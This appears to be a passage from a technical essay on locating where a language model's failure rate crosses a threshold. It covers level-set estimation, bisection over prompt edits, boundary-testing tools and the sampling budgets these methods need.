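Suppose the threshold is 30%, the tolerance is 5 points and a prompt's interval runs from 22% to 45%. The distances from the threshold to the two ends are 8 and 15 points. The ambiguity is the smaller of these, 8 points, and the prompt stays unclassified. If later tests narrow the interval to between 27% and 41%, the algorithm classifies the prompt as above the threshold. If √β_t is 1.96 and the algorithm skips step 2, the ambiguity equals the straddle score.

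Gotovos and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the algorithm classifies every prompt correctly to within ε. This requires a large β_t:

β_t = 2 ln(|D|π²t²/(6δ))

where |D| is the number of candidates. For 5,694 prompts and a δ of 5%, √β_t is 4.9 at the first step and 6.5 at the hundredth, so the intervals are about three times as wide as the straddle rule's. The proof also assumes that the failure rates are a draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, which a surface with a cliff is not under the usual kernels.

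*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) instead draws β_t at each step from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The multiplier √β_t exceeds 1.96 only about 15% of the time, and it doesn't grow with the number of prompts or steps.

Evaluators must also handle pass-or-fail results, which don't fit the normally distributed noise that these methods assume. Letham and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* because experiments on human perception often produce yes-or-no answers. They derived formulas for how one more answer would change the probability that each point is below the threshold, so a search can choose the test expected to be most useful.

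### When the failure rate jumps past the threshold

If the failure rate jumps from 2% to 90%, no prompt has a rate of 30%, so there is no 30% level curve to find. A smooth surrogate will still cross 30% near the jump, but perhaps not exactly at it.

Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, tested methods for finding such boundaries. In one of their simulations, a ball rolls between two valleys, and its speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls determine which valley it stops in. They scored each estimated boundary by F1, which accounts for both missed points and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classification. In the ball simulation, the straddle rule never reached 0.97 within 250 runs from any of 200 starting sets. In a model of a genetic switch, methods that fit a smooth surface never reached 0.95.

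Betti and colleagues did better by recording only which side of the threshold each result was on and training a classifier on these labels. Their method generates new candidates along the classifier's current boundary and tests a well-spread subset of them. An evaluator could label prompts in the same way, but would need several runs for each label, and some labels would be wrong. Betti and colleagues leave noisy results to future work.

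This is consistent with the straddle rule's earlier success on a surface with a jump, because that took 963 tests. A smooth surrogate can direct tests towards a jump, but it may need many of them to locate the jump precisely.

### Bisection along one variable

If the evaluator can change one setting in small steps, they don't need a surrogate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on its own but fails when 1,024 irrelevant sentences come before it. The evaluator tests the question with 512 sentences. If the model mostly passes, the crossing lies between 512 and 1,024, and if it mostly fails, the crossing lies between 0 and 512. The evaluator then repeats the process, each time testing the middle of the remaining range.

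Halving the interval ten times locates one crossing to within 1/1,024 of the path, which is one sentence here. At 12 generations per step, this takes 120 generations, plus 24 to check the two ends. Testing every length from 0 to 1,024 sentences would take 12,300.

Bisection also works on a list of edits. If a passing and a failing wording of the same question differ by eight edits, the evaluator can apply the first four, then two more or two fewer, and after three halvings find an edit that flips the result. Applying the edits in a different order may lead to a different one, because some edits matter only in combination.

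Every intermediate version has to remain a fair test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a test suite that varies 100 problems in seven ways, such as adding non-essential context, at five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 generated versions, or 21%, for reasons such as a changed meaning. An evaluator who bisects without such checks may find where the question stops making sense rather than where the model starts to fail. With only five levels, bisection can also at best narrow a crossing to one of the four gaps between them.

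Bisection returns a location even if the failure rate rises gradually, because a gradual rise also crosses the threshold somewhere. The evaluator therefore has to rerun the final two prompts and compare their failure rates using the tests for a single link described earlier. Failure rates of 2% and 90% indicate a jump, whereas 29% and 31% indicate a slope.

Bryan and colleagues point out that bisection doesn't extend easily to several dimensions, where the boundary is a curve or surface instead of a point. Bisecting along a path finds one point on this boundary, so an evaluator would need many paths to trace its shape.

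### Noisy results

One wrong judgement can ruin a bisection, because the search then discards the half that contains the crossing. The table shows how often this happens in ten halvings if the evaluator counts a version as failing when its share of failures is at least halfway between the failure rates on the two sides.

| Failure rates on the two sides | Runs per step | Chance of at least one wrong turn | Total generations |
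|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 90% | 12 | Under 1% | 120 |
| 20% and 60% | 12 | About 50% | 120 |
| 20% and 60% | 40 | About 3% | 400 |

If the search moves in the wrong direction, all the remaining versions are on the same side of the true crossing, so they tend to give the same result. A long series of passes or failures at the end of a search therefore suggests a mistake, and rerunning the final two versions will usually reveal it.

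Probabilistic bisection assigns a probability to every possible position of the crossing, tests the version that divides the total probability in half, and updates all the probabilities after each run. If the failure rate is 2% below the crossing and 90% above it, a failure at the first midpoint raises the probability that the crossing is in the lower half from 50% to 98%, and a pass raises the probability that it is in the upper half to 91%. Later results can reverse either conclusion because the method never discards a position.

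This saves many runs. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely positions, so narrowing 1,024 positions to one takes ten bits. With rates of 2% and 90%, a run at the midpoint provides 0.69 bits on average, so ten bits take about 15 runs. With rates of 20% and 60%, they take about 80. In practice, the evaluator would need somewhat more runs, and the calculation assumes that the two rates are known and constant. An evaluator who overestimates the difference between them will become too confident of the boundary's position too soon.

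*Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* proves that choosing tests based on earlier results beats random testing when the noise rate is bounded. A sharp jump meets this condition. In the 2% and 90% example, a run has at least a 90% chance of pointing the right way, however close the tested version is to the crossing. On a gradual slope that crosses 50%, a run near the crossing is almost equally likely to point either way. Bisection therefore works best on sharp jumps, where smooth surrogates have the most difficulty.

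### Several crossings

Suppose the model in the earlier example fails only with 301 to 400 irrelevant sentences and with more than 700. Bisection tests 512, where the model passes, and then searches only the upper half. It finds the crossing at 700 but misses the ones at 300 and 400. If the model had passed at both ends of the path, the evaluator would have had no reason to start bisecting.

A coarse scan reduces this risk. The evaluator could test every 64th length, for a total of 17 versions, and then bisect each gap where the result changes. With 12 runs per version, the scan takes 204 generations, and six halvings for each of the three crossings take another 216. The total of 420 is 3% of the number needed to test every length. A failure band narrower than 64 sentences could fall between the scanned lengths, so the spacing should depend on the narrowest band that matters.

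### Boundary testing of driving systems and image classifiers

Software engineers have long tested programs at the limits of their inputs, such as the largest allowed number and the one just below it. Learned systems have no documented limits of this kind, so the tester has to search for them.

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. It makes each initial pair by copying an input that the system handles correctly and altering the copy. An evolutionary algorithm then keeps changing the pairs, favouring those whose two inputs are close together but on opposite sides of the boundary, and those far from the pairs already found. In early trials without the last criterion, the search got stuck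 on a tiny part of the boundary. The tool also regularly replaces some of its weakest pairs with new ones made from other starting inputs.

The researchers tested a digit classifier and a lane-keeping system in a driving simulator, each in a well-trained and a poorly trained version. They counted a failing digit as valid if a person recognised it correctly, and a failing road as valid if its bends met American design guidelines.

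| System | Valid failing inputs, well-trained version | Valid failing inputs, poorly trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 1 of 142 | 56 of 229 |
| Digit classifier | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |

The good driving system left its lane almost exclusively on roads that should not be built. The good digit classifier was 99.1% accurate on the standard test, but most of the failing images at its boundary were still readable. Where a boundary lies can therefore matter more than whether one exists. For prompts, the equivalent check is whether a competent person could still answer the questions on the failing side of the boundary.

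*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that searches for the boundary in a chosen direction. It takes an image, finds the classifier's second most likely label, and uses an image generator to blend in features of that class until the classifier is almost equally confident in both labels. On five image datasets, Mimicry found inputs closer to the boundary than DeepJanus and another tool did. Text inputs can't be blended as smoothly, but on multiple-choice questions an evaluator could similarly focus on the model's second most likely answer.

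### Searches on language models

*ProbeLLM* applies a related idea to language models. Huang and colleagues alternate between writing questions on topics that the search has not yet covered and changing details of questions already tested. To decide which earlier question to build on, the search adds an exploration bonus to each question's record of producing failures:

(failures / tries) + β√(ln N / tries)

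Here, tries is the number of new questions built on this one, N is the same count for its parent in the search tree, and β sets the size of the bonus. If N is 20 and β is 1, a question with 6 failures in 12 tries scores 1.0, and one with 1 failure in 3 tries scores 1.33. The search would choose the second because it has had fewer tries and so gets a larger bonus.

The search then groups the failures, and a language model describes what each group has in common. It bases the description on typical failures from the middle of the group and on the pairs of failures and nearby successes from its edge. For instance, if the tested model fails on long multiplications but passes similar ones with shorter numbers, comparing them should keep the language model from attributing the failures to multiplication in general.

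Huang and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks. They found 11 groups of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2 in the existing benchmarks. On questions based on MMLU, the models' error rates ranged from 36% to 86%. The search chose these questions because failures seemed likely, so these aren't the models' ordinary error rates. Human reviewers also judged about 6% of the reference answers to be wrong, which could account for up to about a sixth of the failures for the model with the 36% error rate.

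The pairs would make good starting points for bisection, although *ProbeLLM* doesn't use them this way. An evaluator could run each question in a pair 12 times to confirm the contrast, list the edits between them, and halve the list until one edit remains.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses "boundary" differently, to mean prompts that a model passes about half the time. Its instruction-following tests combine 823 writing requests with constraints from a list of 83, such as length limits. The search tends to add constraints when a prompt is too easy and to use fewer when it is too hard. The reward for each prompt is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is its pass rate.

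Rewarding prompts with failure rates near 50% is a sensible way to measure ability, because these prompts best distinguish between models of similar strength. But it would give little reward to prompts on either side of a sharp jump in the failure rate. If adding one constraint raises the rate from 2% to 90%, the prompts with and without the constraint receive rewards of 0.2 and 0.04, while a prompt with a 50% failure rate receives 1 even if the rate changes only gradually around it.

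### Regions that the search never samples

Like ProEval's search, any search guided by a smooth surrogate can miss a small failure region. For example, two prompts 0.1 apart might both have a measured failure rate of exactly 2%. With the smooth kernel from the wombling section, with σ at 0.3 and ℓ at 0.5, the Gaussian process estimates a rate of about 2% halfway between them, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. Even if prompts in that gap actually fail 90% of the time, the straddle rule is very unlikely to select one for testing. The algorithm of Gotovos and colleagues would classify the gap as safe and never return to it. A jump Gaussian process could fit the region's edges better, but only after a test had found a failure there.

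The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the budget for randomly chosen prompts. If a region contains 1% of the prompts that the evaluator might draw, n random draws all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ, so it takes 299 draws to have at least a 95% chance of hitting the region. It takes 29 draws for a region of 10% and 2,995 for a region of 0.1%.

Hitting the region doesn't guarantee a failure. With one run per prompt, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a 1% region takes:

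| Failure rate inside the region | Random prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 90% | 332 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 10% | 2,995 |

At this stage, running many prompts once is better than running fewer prompts repeatedly. If prompts inside the region fail half the time, running each prompt five times would reduce the number of prompts from 598 to 308 but raise the number of generations from 598 to 1,540.

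Another option is space-filling, which chooses each new prompt to be as far as possible from those already tested. This avoids large gaps on a map with a few dimensions, but in an embedding even the nearest prompts can be far apart. Betti and colleagues found that evenly spread points beat every adaptive method early in the search for their most winding boundary. They suggest starting with a larger spread-out set when the boundary is likely to be complicated. They also warn that their method refines regions it has already found and has no clear way to discover separate ones.

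Random prompts also give a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, unlike prompts chosen by a search. But they only cover the kinds of input their source contains. If an evaluator samples from a benchmark with no numbers longer than ten digits, they won't find a failure that begins at eleven digits, however many prompts they draw.

We can estimate in advance the resources a complete search will need. Suppose a failure region covers 1% of prompts and has a 50% failure rate, while the failure rate elsewhere is 2%.

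| Stage | Generations |
|---|---|
| Run 598 random prompts once | 598 |
| Rerun the failing prompts (about 15) 12 times each | 180 |
| Bisect between three confirmed failures and similar passing prompts, with up to ten halvings and 20 runs per step | 600 |
| Run the final two prompts of each bisection 50 more times | 300 |

The total is about 1,680 generations, or 6% of the number needed to run all of Broadwater and Broadwater's prompts five times. For a region a tenth as large, the random stage alone would need 5,990 prompts, while each bisection would take as many generations as before. When failure regions are rare, most generations therefore go to finding them rather than locating their edges.
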